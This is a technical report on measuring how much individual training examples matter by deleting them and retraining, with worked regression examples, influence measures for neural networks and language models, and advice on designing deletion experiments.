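# Measuring how much individual training examples matter by removing them and retraining

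## What deleting an example and retraining measures

Leave-one-out retraining measures how much a single training example matters to a machine-learning model. An experimenter trains a model on the full dataset, deletes one example, retrains from scratch on the rest, and compares the two models on a chosen output. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s for linear regression, to check whether a fitted line depended on one or two unusual observations. Researchers now apply it, or approximations that need less computation, to image classifiers and language models, in some cases to find mislabelled or maliciously planted data. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) also mentions copyright disputes and fair payment in data markets. The wider field, training data attribution, covers any method, with or without retraining, that attributes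 a model's behaviour to its training examples.

### How training works and where chance enters

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a list of probabilities for the possible labels. It has a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. A training example is one item of the data the network learns from, such as a labelled image or a sequence of text. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's output on an example is from the desired output, so a smaller loss is better.

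Training starts from random initial weights. The computer takes a small batch of examples, works out the gradient of the loss on them (the direction in which a change of weights raises the loss fastest) and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. Then it does the same with the next batch, often many thousands of times over. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, one step reads

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ Σ ∇ℓ(θₜ, z)

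where θₜ stands for the weights at step t, ℓ for the loss and ∇ℓ for its gradient. The learning rate ηₜ sets the length of the step, and the sum runs over the examples z in the batch. One full pass through the data is an epoch. Image classifiers usually go through many epochs, large language models often through only one.

Training programs randomly choose the initial weights and the order in which examples are batched, and many also crop or flip each image at random. A seed, the number that starts the program's random-number generator, fixes all of these choices. The results can still vary because graphics processors can add long lists of numbers in a different order on each run, which slightly changes the rounding. This report uses "training noise" to mean all the differences between models trained on identical data.

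### The definition and its sign

Write L(q, S) for the loss on a query q, meaning the test input on which the experimenter measures the effect, after training on the data set S. Write S∖z for the same data without the example z. The leave-one-out influence of z on q is then

influence(z, q) = L(q, S∖z) − L(q, S)

*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022), a survey of the field, gives the definition in this form, and we use the same sign convention below. A positive value means that the loss goes up when z is missing, so z was helping. For example, if the loss on a query is 0.30 with z and 0.34 without it, the influence is +0.04. A negative value means that the model does better on the query without z. For outputs where higher is better, such as accuracy or the probability of the right answer, we subtract the value without z from the value with z, so that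 positive still means helpful.

The order of subtraction varies in the literature. Wang and colleagues define leave-one-out influence as the full model's loss minus the loss of the model retrained without the example, which gives helpful examples negative scores. Two pages later, they define a closely related measure with the order reversed. Anyone comparing published scores has to check the order first.

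The formula doesn't show everything that affects the value. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that the value can change with the architecture, the training algorithm, the rest of the training set and even the random seed. An influence score is therefore specific to the example, the query and the whole training set-up.

### Deletion in linear regression

Linear regression illustrates the definition well because one can compute the effect of a deletion exactly and by hand. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed a measure of how far the fitted coefficients move when one observation is removed. Cook and Weisberg (1982) wrote a book on the subject, *Residuals and Influence in Regression*, and called the technique case deletion diagnostics.

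Take n points and fit a straight line by least squares, that is, choose the slope and intercept that make the sum of the squared vertical gaps between points and line as small as possible. The gap at point i is its residual, eᵢ. Its leverage, hᵢ, is the rate at which the line follows the point: raise yᵢ by 1 and the line at xᵢ rises by hᵢ. Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture 20* (2015) gives the formula for a single predictor,

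hᵢ = 1/n + (xᵢ − x̄)² / Σⱼ(xⱼ − x̄)²

where x̄ is the mean of the x-values. Leverage therefore depends on x alone and grows with distance from the mean. It lies between 0 and 1, and the leverages of all the points add up to the number of fitted coefficients, which for a line is 2. With several predictors, as *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) sets out, the leverages are the diagonal entries of the "hat matrix" H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ, X being the table of predictor values.

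A short argument shows why nobody has to refit the line. Suppose someone has already refitted it without point i, and let dᵢ be the gap between yᵢ and this new line. Put the point back, but at the height where the new line passes. It adds no error there, so the new line is still the best fit to all n points. Now slide the point to its true height, a distance dᵢ. By the definition of leverage the line follows it by hᵢdᵢ, which leaves a gap of (1 − hᵢ)dᵢ. Every point is now back in its original place, so that gap must be the ordinary residual eᵢ. Hence

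dᵢ = eᵢ / (1 − hᵢ)

and both quantities on the right come from the single fit to the full data. The same slide gives the slope:

slope without i = slope − (xᵢ − x̄)dᵢ / Σⱼ(xⱼ − x̄)²

Cook foresaw the complaint that the measure would call for n + 1 separate regressions, and answered it with a matrix identity that comes to the same thing. Cook's distance itself adds up the squared changes that a deletion causes in all the fitted values and divides by p s², where p is the number of coefficients and s² the estimated variance of the noise. It too reduces to quantities from one fit:

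Dᵢ = eᵢ² hᵢ / (p s² (1 − hᵢ)²)

A point can matter because it lies far from the line, or because few other points constrain the line where it sits. Cook gives a hypothetical pair with equal Cook's distances, in which one point has a residual of one standard error and a leverage of 0.9, and the other has a residual of more than five standard errors and a leverage of 0.25. The same paper also analyzes real employment figures for 1947 to 1962. The year with the largest residual, in standard errors, was 1956, with a Cook's distance of 0.23. Deleting 1951, the first full year of the Korean War, moved the fit most, with a Cook's distance of 0.61, although that year had neither the largest residual nor the largest leverage.

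### A regression with five points

Hammoudeh and Lowd illustrate the fragility of least squares with data from the line y = 2x and one outlier at x = 5, y = 1.2. A version small enough to check by hand has four points exactly on that line, (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 6) and (4, 8), plus the same outlier.

The mean of x is 3 and the mean of y is 4.24. The sum of (x − 3)² is 10, and the sum of (x − 3)y is −4 − 4 + 0 + 8 + 2.4 = 2.4. The slope is therefore 0.24, whereas the four good points alone would give a slope of 2. The intercept is 4.24 − 3 × 0.24 = 3.52. At x = 5 the fitted value is 4.72, so the outlier's residual is 1.2 − 4.72 = −3.52. Its leverage is 1/5 + 4/10 = 0.6.

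By formula, the gap between the deleted example and the refitted line is −3.52 / 0.4 = −8.8, and the new slope is 0.24 − 2 × (−8.8) / 10 = 2. Both results match the line y = 2x, which equals 10 at x = 5, 8.8 above the example's y-value of 1.2.

The table repeats the calculation for each of the five points. Its last column gives each point's influence on the squared error at the query x = 6, y = 12. That error is 49.6 when the model is trained on all five points.

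| Deleted point | Leverage | Residual | Slope after deletion | Cook's distance | Influence on the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0.6 | −1.76 | −0.64 | 0.56 | +27.9 |
| (2, 4) | 0.3 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 6) | 0.2 | +1.76 | 0.24 | 0.05 | +6.4 |
| (4, 8) | 0.3 | +3.52 | −0.26 | 0.37 | +41.7 |
| (5, 1.2) | 0.6 | −3.52 | 2.00 | 2.25 | −49.6 |

The outlier and the good point (4, 8) have residuals of the same size, so the residuals alone don't show which one is distorting the fit. Deletion distinguishes them because their effects have opposite signs. The ranking of points also depends on the query. Cook's distance, which combines the changes in all the fitted values, ranks (1, 2) above (4, 8), but the order is reversed for a prediction at x = 6.

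The point (2, 4) lies on the true line, and its influence is zero only because the line distorted by the outlier happens to pass through it. Without the outlier, all four remaining points would have an influence of exactly zero, because any three of them determine the same line. An example with a leave-one-out score of zero makes no difference given the rest of the data, but it may still carry information.

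### The difference from cross-validation

Leave-one-out cross-validation uses the same n deletions to estimate a model's error on new data. It has each refitted model predict the point left out of its fit, then averages the squared gaps dᵢ² over all the points. In the example this average is 25.4, compared with an average squared error of 6.2 on the points used for the fit, which suggests that the line will predict new data less accurately than it fits the existing points.

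Cross-validation gives one number for the whole model, so it does not rank the examples. Even the separate gaps are a poor guide to which examples help. The point (4, 8) has a gap of 5.0 when left out, the second largest of the five, but it is the most helpful example for the query at x = 6. Influence compares models trained with and without an example on the same query, while cross-validation changes the query with every deletion and does not use a model trained on all the examples. *Linear Model and Extensions* likewise treats leaving one out as a guard against overfitting and, separately, as a way to assess the impact of single observations.

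### What is lost in a neural network

The shortcut for regression requires a unique best line, which exists as long as the x-values are not all the same, and a fitting procedure that always finds it. Neither condition holds for a neural network. Its loss surface, plotted over the weights, has many low regions, and training usually stops before settling in any of them. *Under the Influence* (2026) adds that this surface is often singular or negatively curved. A singular surface is flat in some directions, so the matrix that would take the place of XᵀX has no inverse. The argument with the sliding point also fails, because its first step assumes that if a model was the best fit without the point, training would return the same model after the point is added back.

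An example's influence on a network also depends on when it appears in training, so two identical copies of a text can have different influence. In regression, the order of the rows doesn't matter. In a network, removing z from its batch shifts the weights at that step by ηₜ∇ℓ(θₜ, z). This changes the weights at which every later gradient is evaluated, so the shift can grow or die away over the rest of training. Wang and colleagues give the example of an early text about quantum computing, whose effect on the final model shrinks if many similar texts follow but lasts if it remains one of the few on its subject.

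No exact formula replaces retraining here, but influence functions can estimate its effect from gradients and curvature. Scoring all n examples by leave-one-out takes n + 1 training runs, or 50,001 for a set of 50,000 images. *Under the Influence* calls one retraining per example infeasible for large language models.

Even someone who could pay for all those runs would not have the answer yet. Two runs on the very same data give two different models, with different losses on the query, so a single pair of runs will show a difference even if z has no effect whatever. The usual remedy is to redefine the target as an average. The expected leave-one-out influence is

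E[L(q, S∖z)] − E[L(q, S)]

where E stands for the mean over the randomness of training. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) builds this average into its general definition of influence, and insists that the value has a meaning only relative to a stated training process.

Averaging over training runs can hide how much an example's influence varies between them. *f-INE* (2025) gives a hypothetical case with two suspect examples. Deleting the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while deleting the second raises it by 1 point, but only in one run out of ten. Both therefore have an expected influence of −0.1 points. For someone who will retrain only once, deleting the first is the better choice, because deleting the second will probably make no visible difference. Deleting the second is better for someone who will train many times and keep the best run.

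## Choosing the quantity to measure

Before training anything, an experimenter has to choose which output to measure, whether the question concerns one model or many, and what to hold fixed when removing the example. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* shows that different choices can produce different rankings of the same examples, even when every effect is computed exactly.

### The output

A classifier first gives every possible label a raw score, called a logit. It then converts the logits f into probabilities, pₖ = exp(fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ). For a query whose correct label is y, the experimenter can compare any of these:

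- loss: −log p_y
- logit: f_y
- hard margin: f_y minus the largest logit among the wrong labels
- soft margin: log(p_y / (1 − p_y))
- correctness: 1 if f_y is the largest logit, otherwise 0

Loss responds to small changes in confidence, while correctness changes only when the predicted label does. The hard margin measures how far the predicted label is from changing. Suppose a network assigns a photo of a cat the logits 3, 2 and 0 for cat, dog and fox. The table shows the effects of three separate deletions, ignoring training noise. As before, a positive value means the example was helping.

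| Deleted example | Logits without it | Influence on loss | On cat logit | On hard margin | On correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 2, 1.5 | +0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2.5, 1.4, −0.6 | −0.03 | +0.5 | −0.1 | 0 |
| C | 3, 3.1, 0 | +0.42 | 0 | +1.1 | +1 |

Deleting example B lowers all three logits, but it lowers the wrong ones most. B therefore looks helpful when measured by the logit for "cat" and slightly harmful when measured by the loss. Deleting example C changes the prediction but leaves the logit for "cat" unchanged, so C scores zero on that measure.

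Test-set accuracy averages correctness over all queries. If C determines whether the model classifies this one photo out of 10,000 correctly, and nothing else changes, deleting C lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. If the deletion also corrects a mistake on another photo, average accuracy does not change. The average is the right quantity for cleaning a dataset, while correctness on a single query is the right one for explaining a prediction. When the query is the deleted example itself, the example's influence on accuracy is its memorization score.

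*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* compares four of these outputs on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, using a simple model with a single best solution. To isolate the effect of the output, the experiment applies one extra training step on each example and computes the change exactly. Loss and soft margin give identical rankings, as they must for a single query, because the soft margin falls whenever the loss rises. The hard margin and the logit rank the examples quite differently.

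The choice also affects how well a method finds mislabeled examples. In one experiment from the same paper, a fifth of the labels in a set of 45,000 small photographs were wrong. Detection was measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0.20. TracIn, which rates examples using gradients saved during training, reached 0.35 with the loss on a trusted set of images and 0.60 with the logit of the correct label. Removing the top-ranked tenth and retraining raised test accuracy by 1.06 points with the loss and 3.20 points with the logit. For LiSSA, which estimates influence functions, switching from the loss to the logit lowered the score from 0.54 to 0.42, and the hard margin did best at 0.59. These scores come from approximations, so part of the gap may reflect how well each method approximates a given output.

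Language models have even more outputs to choose from, because a response has many parts. The same researchers fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-8B on science questions, some with wrong answers and others with mismatched explanations. Scores based on the answer's logit or margin identified the wrong answers well (0.64 to 0.94), while scores based on the loss over the explanation hardly identified them (0.11 to 0.13). For the mismatched explanations, a gradient-similarity method scored 0.60 with the explanation loss and 0.24 with the answer margin. The loss over a full response is an average over all its tokens, so a few decisive tokens can have little effect on it.

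### One run or the average over runs

Let s stand for every random choice in a training run. The effect of deleting z in that run is

influence_s(z, q) = L_s(q, S∖z) − L_s(q, S)

with the same s on both sides. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, call this setting single-model data attribution. It suits questions about a model that already exists, such as what one text contributed to a chatbot's answer yesterday. Expected leave-one-out influence, the mean of influence_s over s, suits someone choosing data for a training recipe that they or others will run again.

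The effect of an example in one training run can differ in sign from its average effect across seeds. Suppose four seeds give losses of 0.30, 0.36, 0.28 and 0.34 with the example, and 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 and 0.36 without it. Subtracting the loss with the example from the loss without it gives one-run effects of +0.04, −0.03, +0.05 and +0.02, with a mean of +0.02. The example helps on average, but the second model would have had a lower loss without it.

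Ilyas and Engstrom show why data alone cannot explain a particular model when the seed is free to vary. Let Y be the output of a run on a given dataset and g any prediction of Y made from the dataset alone. Then

E[(g − Y)²] = (g − E[Y])² + Var(Y)

A better method can shrink the first term to zero. The second term is the variance caused by training noise, which no choice of g affects. Fixing the seed removes this variance, so the output depends only on the data. A method that accurately predicts the output of a single run can also predict the average, by repeating the prediction over many seeds and taking the mean. But the average gives little information about any single run.

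Both quantities keep the other training examples unchanged. Subsampled influence, covered in a later section, also averages over random subsets of those examples.

### The spread of outcomes

A deletion can leave the average alone and still change what a person who retrains should expect. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore compare the whole distribution of outputs over training runs. Write X for the output of a random run on all the data and Y for the output of a random run without z. They propose three measures:

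- mean influence: E[X] − E[Y]
- variance influence: Var(Y) − Var(X)
- Wasserstein influence: W₂(X, Y)

The Wasserstein distance W₂ measures how far one distribution has to move to become the other. For a single-number output and equally many runs of each kind, the experimenter sorts both lists of outputs, pairs them in order and takes the root mean square of the gaps. If both distributions are normal, the result is

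W₂² = (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

For instance, suppose one deletion shifts the mean by 0.3 and leaves the standard deviation at 0.1. Its Wasserstein influence is 0.3. Another deletion shifts the mean by only 0.1 but raises the standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.6, so its Wasserstein influence is √(0.01 + 0.25) ≈ 0.51. The second deletion has the larger Wasserstein influence even though it shifts the mean less.

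Mlodozeniec and colleagues found this pattern in a small regression task with one input variable. Deleting the point they label x₃₀ shifted the mean prediction most. Deleting x₃₁ shifted the mean only modestly but made predictions vary far more between retrained models, and x₃₁ had the largest Wasserstein influence. They also searched MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, for images whose removal was predicted to make the output vary less from run to run with little change in its mean, and retraining confirmed the prediction. Such a search is useful for making training more repeatable.

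To see how often the measures differ, they retrained on random subsets of two datasets and ranked the subsets by each measure. The top tenths by mean influence and by Wasserstein influence overlapped by 47% on a concrete-strength dataset and 54% on MNIST. The top tenths by mean and by variance overlapped by 8% and 11%, about as much as two unrelated rankings would. The samples were probably small, because the largest possible distance they report between rankings is 200, which corresponds to 20 subsets. A tenth would then be two subsets. The distances between the full rankings support the same conclusion, more clearly for concrete than for MNIST.

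The distributional view appeared earlier in privacy research. In *Leave-one-out Distinguishability in Machine Learning*, Ye, Borovykh and colleagues (2023) define influence as the change in an algorithm's output distribution when a few points are added to the training set. They use the same quantity to measure memorization and information leakage, and check it with membership inference attacks, which are attempts to tell whether a given record was in the training data.

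### Influence as a hypothesis test

*f-INE* develops the link to privacy into a statistical test. Someone trains a model with or without the example, and a statistician who sees only the output has to decide which. The null hypothesis is that the example was in the data. A false alarm (type I error, with probability α) means declaring the example absent when it was present, and a miss (type II error, with probability β) means declaring it present when it was absent. The trade-off function T(α) gives the lowest miss rate that any test can reach with a false-alarm rate of at most α. The more an example matters, the lower this curve lies.

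The curve distinguishes the two suspect examples at the end of the last section, whose deletions have the same average effect. Deleting one always adds 0.1 points of accuracy, while deleting the other adds 1 point in a tenth of runs. With no other noise, someone who trains k times and keeps the best run gains 0.1 points from the first deletion, whatever k is. From the second, they gain 1 − 0.9ᵏ points on average, which is 0.1 for one run, 0.19 for two and 0.65 for ten.

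We now add ordinary training noise, which is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The best test classifies the example as absent whenever accuracy exceeds a threshold, which sets the false-alarm rate. The table gives the share of deletions this test detects in a single run (1 − β).

| False-alarm rate | Steady deletion detected | Rare deletion detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.4% | 10.9% |
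| 5% | 12.6% | 14.5% |
| 20% | 36.6% | 28.0% |

The curves cross, so neither deletion has more influence at every error rate. An analyst who tolerates few false alarms will detect the rare deletion more often than the steady one, and the reverse is true for an analyst who tolerates many.

*f-INE* gets back to a single ranking with an argument about how training works. Training consists of many similar small steps, and the trade-off curve of such a process approaches the curve for two normal distributions with equal spread. The only remaining quantity is the distance μ between their means, in standard deviations:

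μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching quantile of the standard normal distribution. The steady deletion has μ = 0.5 at every error rate. The rare deletion does not fit the formula, which gives μ = 1.09 at a false-alarm rate of 1% and 0.26 at 20%. When runs fall into two groups of outcomes, as they do here, a single μ can mislead, and looking at the whole curve is safer.

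Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of runs with and without the example, so *f-INE* estimates it from gradients collected during one run. In a test with the language model Llama-3.1-8B, *f-INE* gave a subtly slanted training text about Joe Biden a score of 2.64, while LESS, which averages similar gradient measurements, gave it 0.04. The averages with and without the text were close, but one distribution had a long tail. These distributions show variation between 100 saved stages of a single run, so they are only indirect evidence of how outcomes vary across runs.

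### Deleting an example at one moment

Everything so far removes an example from the whole of training. An experimenter can instead remove it from one step and leave the other steps as they were. Wang and colleagues call the result trajectory-specific leave-one-out influence:

influence_t(z, q) = L(q, θ′_T) − L(q, θ_T)

where θ_T stands for the final weights of the actual run and θ′_T for the final weights of a run that uses the same batches but skips z at step t. In a run with several epochs, z still appears in the others unless the experimenter removes it there too.

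Each later step k multiplies the shift in the weights by approximately I − ηₖHₖ, where ηₖ is the learning rate and Hₖ is the matrix of second derivatives (curvatures) of the loss on that step's batch. With a single weight and ηₖHₖ = 0.01 at every step, 37% of the initial shift remains after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500. Where the curvature is negative, the factor exceeds 1 and the shift grows.

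Wang and colleagues used this approximation to score training batches for Pythia-410M, a small language model, on 1% of the Pile, a large text collection. The batches' influence on the final model was very high in a brief opening phase, stayed low for a long stretch and then rose gradually towards the end. To test whether this pattern could guide data selection, they chose batches whose gradients matched those of a validation set. Selecting batches this way only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked almost as well as selecting them throughout, and took less than a fifth of the computation for selection. This experiment is stronger evidence than the influence scores, because the scores assume plain gradient descent, while language models usually train with the more complicated Adam optimizer.

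Timing can change which training example is most influential. In one experiment, the language model GPT-2 was trained for three epochs, and a copy of one training text was used as the query. The most influential text after the first epoch was a different text, about war history. The copied text ranked first only after the second and third epochs. A quantity that accounts for timing therefore suits decisions about when to show a model certain data or when to put effort into selecting it.

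### Starting from a finished model

People often download a model without the code or the intermediate weights that produced it. They cannot rerun its training, so they cannot measure what an example contributed. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, suggest asking how sensitive the finished model is to the example. The experimenter trains the model further on all the data, does the same without z, and compares:

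sensitivity(z, q) = E[L(q, θ_f + Δ(S∖z))] − E[L(q, θ_f + Δ(S))]

Here θ_f is the downloaded weights, Δ is the change that further training makes to them, and the mean is over the randomness of that training. Comparing with θ_f alone would be a mistake, because most networks are still improving when training stops, so extra training would change the loss even if z had no effect. Sensitivity can be low for an example that mattered greatly in the original run, since leaving it out of the extra training does not undo its earlier effect.

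### Learners that collect their own data

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards for its own actions, so what it learns today affects which data it collects tomorrow. Companies also train language models this way after the initial training on text. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, distinguishes two ways to delete an early observation z. Replay keeps the later data d as they were. Recollection lets the changed learner gather new data d′. If F is the quality of the final model, higher being better, then

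replay effect = F(z, d) − F(no z, d)

recollection effect = E[F(z, d)] − E[F(no z, d′)]

where each E averages over the data that the learner in question could go on to collect. For a fixed training set the later data do not depend on the learner, and the distinction disappears.

The effects can have opposite signs. For example, suppose a program keeps a score for each of two options, adds every reward to the score of the option it tried, and tries the higher-scoring option next. Option B is better, so let F be B's score minus A's. The scores start at 0 for A and 1 for B. A first trial of A happens to bring a reward of 2, so the program tries A again and gets −4. The final scores are −2 for A and 1 for B, so F = 3.

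If the first trial is removed and the second is kept the same, the scores are −4 and 1, and F = 5. Replay therefore gives the first trial an effect of −2, which makes it look harmful. But without the first trial, the program would actually have tried B next. If B gives a reward of 1, the scores are 0 and 2, and F = 2, so the recollection effect is +1. The lucky reward was misleading in itself, but it led the program to find out how bad A could be.

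Problems of this kind are called bandits, and Rege proves that such reversals can happen in a two-step bandit where the learner chooses at random with adjustable probabilities. The proof keeps the observation in the record and slightly changes how strongly the learner updates on it. Rege explains the reversal by saying that a reward of zero steers the learner towards the better option, but under the paper's update rule a zero reward changes nothing. The example above shows the reversal without this inconsistency.

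The recollection effect equals the average replay effect plus a correction for the change in later data. Rege shows that replay alone cannot determine this correction in general, because two environments can give the same results on every replay and still respond differently to a changed learner. If the learner affects later data only through its actions, and the experimenter knows the probabilities of those actions, the experimenter can recover the correction by reweighting the recorded data. If the learning rate is small and the learner keeps trying every option, the correction shrinks in proportion to the square of the learning rate, and replay is a good substitute.

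### Comparing results that answer different questions

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, say that papers commonly confuse the effect in one realized run with the effect of reshuffling the data and retraining. They give a short example and cite three papers without explaining what each got wrong. The charge is hard to support against one of the three, by Mlodozeniec and colleagues, because it explicitly defines its target as a distribution over runs and treats the fixed-randomness case separately.

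Other work supports the general complaint better. Rege sorts earlier work by what it perturbs, what happens to later data and what it evaluates, and finds that papers use similar language for different targets. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* argues that when two methods disagree, researchers often blame approximation error even though the methods estimate different things. For example, Wang and colleagues compared influence functions with the results of exactly deleting examples from one training run on handwritten digits, first from the last epoch only and then from every epoch. The influence function gave the same scores in both cases, and these correlated very weakly with the deletion results. Influence functions ignore when an example appears in training, so the weak correlation with one run doesn't show how well they estimate an average over many runs.

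The table lists a suitable output and quantity for common purposes.

| Purpose | Output | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Explain one prediction of an existing model | Loss or margin on that query | Effect in the realized run |
| Choose data for a recipe that people will rerun | Average loss or accuracy on a test set | Expected leave-one-out influence |
| Keep the best of k runs | Test accuracy | Change in the expected best result of k runs |
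| Make retraining more repeatable | Any output that should stay stable | Variance influence |
| Find any change in the range of outcomes | Loss or margin on chosen queries | Wasserstein influence |
| Judge whether an outsider could tell that a record was in the data | Loss on that record | Trade-off curve, or μ if the curve fits |
| Measure memorization | Accuracy on the deleted example | Memorization score |
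| Decide when to show or select data | Validation loss | Effect of deletion at one step |
| Study a downloaded model without its training code | Loss on chosen queries | Sensitivity to further training |
| Credit an early experience in reinforcement learning | Quality of the final model | Recollection effect |

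## Setting up a deletion so that only the example changes

A deletion experiment compares two training runs that should differ only in whether one example is included. Removing the example can also change the order of the remaining data, the size of a batch or the number of training steps, and each of these affects the final model too.

### The procedure

1. Choose the queries, the output and the candidates, meaning the examples to delete. Draw the candidates at random, or by a rule that uses no influence scores, and fix the list before computing any scores.
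2. Choose the hyperparameters (learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and other settings that training does not adjust itself) on the full data, and then leave them alone.
3. For each seed, train one model on all the data and one model without each candidate. With m candidates and k seeds, this takes k(m + 1) runs.
4. For each seed, candidate and query, subtract the full-data model's loss from the loss of the model trained without the candidate. Store these differences separately and average over seeds afterwards.

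Every candidate can be compared with the same full-data model for a given seed, so 50 candidates take 51 runs per seed instead of 100. If that model is unusually good, every candidate looks more helpful than it is. The error shifts all the values for a query equally, so the candidates' ranking does not change.

### Ways to delete

Suppose a dataset has nine examples, A to I, and training uses batches of three. The table shows one epoch after deleting B in four ways.

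| Way of deleting B | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | A B C | D E F | G H I |
| Drop B from the list, then form batches | A C D | E F G | H I |
| Drop B from its batch | A C | D E F | G H I |
| Give B zero weight in the loss | A (B) C | D E F | G H I |
| Replace B with X | A X C | D E F | G H I |

Dropping B from the list changes every batch from the first one on. If the program discards incomplete batches, the run also loses H, I and one of its three steps. Shuffling makes the problem worse, because the same seed can put eight items in a completely different order from nine. Shuffling and batching the original list before removing B avoids these problems.

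Shifted batches add noise to estimates of the expected leave-one-out influence, but they do not bias them as long as the number of steps stays the same, because this influence is an average over random orders. When measuring the effect in one particular run, shifted batches cause an error, because part of the measured difference comes from the new order.

Dropping B from its batch leaves the later batches alone but changes the weight of B's neighbours. Training code usually averages the gradients in a batch instead of adding them up. Let b be the batch size, g_z the gradient of the deleted example and ḡ the mean gradient of the others. The deletion then changes the batch gradient by

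- (ḡ − g_z) / b, if the program divides by the b − 1 examples that remain
- −g_z / b, if it still divides by b

If z is removed from a batch of eight and the summed gradient is divided by seven, each remaining example gets 14% more weight. At that step, this has the same effect as replacing z with an example whose gradient is the average of the other seven. Dividing by eight instead removes only z's contribution.

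Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, deleted examples by giving them zero weight. A deleted example stays in its batch and still uses up random numbers, for instance for cropping, so later examples get the same crops as they would without the deletion. However, it can still affect the other examples in its batch through batch normalization, a common type of layer that rescales each example using the mean and spread of the batch.

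Replacement keeps the batch size, the order and the number of steps, but it measures something else. If R is the dataset without z, then

L(q, R + x) − L(q, R + z) = [L(q, R) − L(q, R + z)] − [L(q, R) − L(q, R + x)]

which is the influence of z minus the influence that the substitute x has when added to R. Replacement therefore suits the question of whether z is better than a typical example, provided the experimenter averages over many random substitutes.

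The number of training steps matters most when the experimenter deletes many examples at once. In *LoRIF*, a paper on more efficient influence functions, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) deleted up to a quarter of 232,585 blocks of text and still trained for three epochs. Deleting a quarter reduced training from about 87,000 steps to 65,000. They warn that any comparison with the full-data model includes the effect of shorter training.

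### Paired runs

Two runs form a pair if they share a seed, and therefore their initial weights and data order, and differ only in the deletion. Let σ₀ and σ₁ be the standard deviations of the query loss across seeds with and without the example, and let ρ be the correlation between the two losses in a pair. The variance of the paired difference is

Var(L₁ − L₀) = σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀

When both standard deviations equal σ, the variance of the difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ) for paired runs and 2σ² for unpaired runs. Averaging over k pairs divides the variance by k. Pairing does not change the expected difference, so it improves the estimate whenever ρ is positive.

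In the four-seed example from the last section, the losses have a variance of 0.00133 with the training example and 0.00020 without it. Their covariance is 0.00013, which corresponds to a correlation ρ of only 0.26. The paired difference therefore has a variance of 0.00133 + 0.00020 − 2 × 0.00013 = 0.00127, 17% below the 0.00153 for unpaired runs.

*The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (2026) reports a larger gain for two small language models, although it tested a change to the architecture, not the data. The output was perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. Pairing by seed cut the standard deviation from 2.25 to 1.55 for a model with 79 million parameters and from 4.80 to 3.36 for one with 318 million, which roughly halves the variance. These figures are imprecise because they come from only three seeds.

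Using a single set of initial weights for the whole experiment reduces the noise further, but the result then applies only to those weights. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether deletion effects could be distinguished from noise, using a small image classifier and 150 handwritten digits. The average p-value was 0.33 when the initial weights varied and 0.025 when only the batches varied. K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, show how little such results carry over to other initial weights. They kept the initial weights and hyperparameters the same within each comparison, then repeated all the deletions from different initial weights. On about 1,000 handwritten digits, the two sets of influence scores had an average rank correlation of 0.04.

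### How small changes grow during training

Pairing works only if the two runs stay similar apart from the effect of the example. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, tested whether runs stay similar after the smallest possible change to one initial weight. They trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, then trained it again with only the last binary digit of that weight changed.

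The two models' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. Both models finished at about 90% accuracy. Across 100 runs that each changed a different weight in this way, pairs of models still disagreed on 10.6% of test images, almost as many as the 10.7% when Summers and Dinneen varied the initial weights, data order, cropping and hardware arithmetic all together.

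These results allow a rough estimate of ρ. If two runs share a seed, the variation that a one-digit change causes is variation that pairing cannot remove. Hence

ρ ≈ 1 − (standard deviation with a one-digit change / standard deviation with everything varied)²

| Task | SD of test loss, everything varied | SD of test loss, one digit changed | Estimated ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 14 layers | 0.0072 | 0.0068 | 0.11 |
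| ImageNet (large photo set), 18 layers | 0.0027 | 0.0026 | 0.07 |
| MNIST, small network | 0.0022 | 0.0011 | 0.75 |

Pairing would remove three quarters of the variance on MNIST and almost none on the two harder tasks. These estimates are rough, and the same calculation with accuracy gives correlations of 0.35 for CIFAR-10 and 0.42 for MNIST. Deleting an example is also a larger change than changing one bit, so the true correlation is probably no higher.

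Summers and Dinneen report that making GPU arithmetic exactly repeatable slows training by about 15%. At ρ = 0.11, this extra time roughly cancels the time saved by pairing. Exact repeatability is necessary for measuring the effect in one particular run, but not for estimating an average over many seeds on a task like CIFAR-10.

The growth depends on the shape of the loss surface. For a linear model, which has no hidden layers, a one-digit change altered no test predictions. Adding one hidden layer raised the standard deviation of accuracy to 0.28 points.

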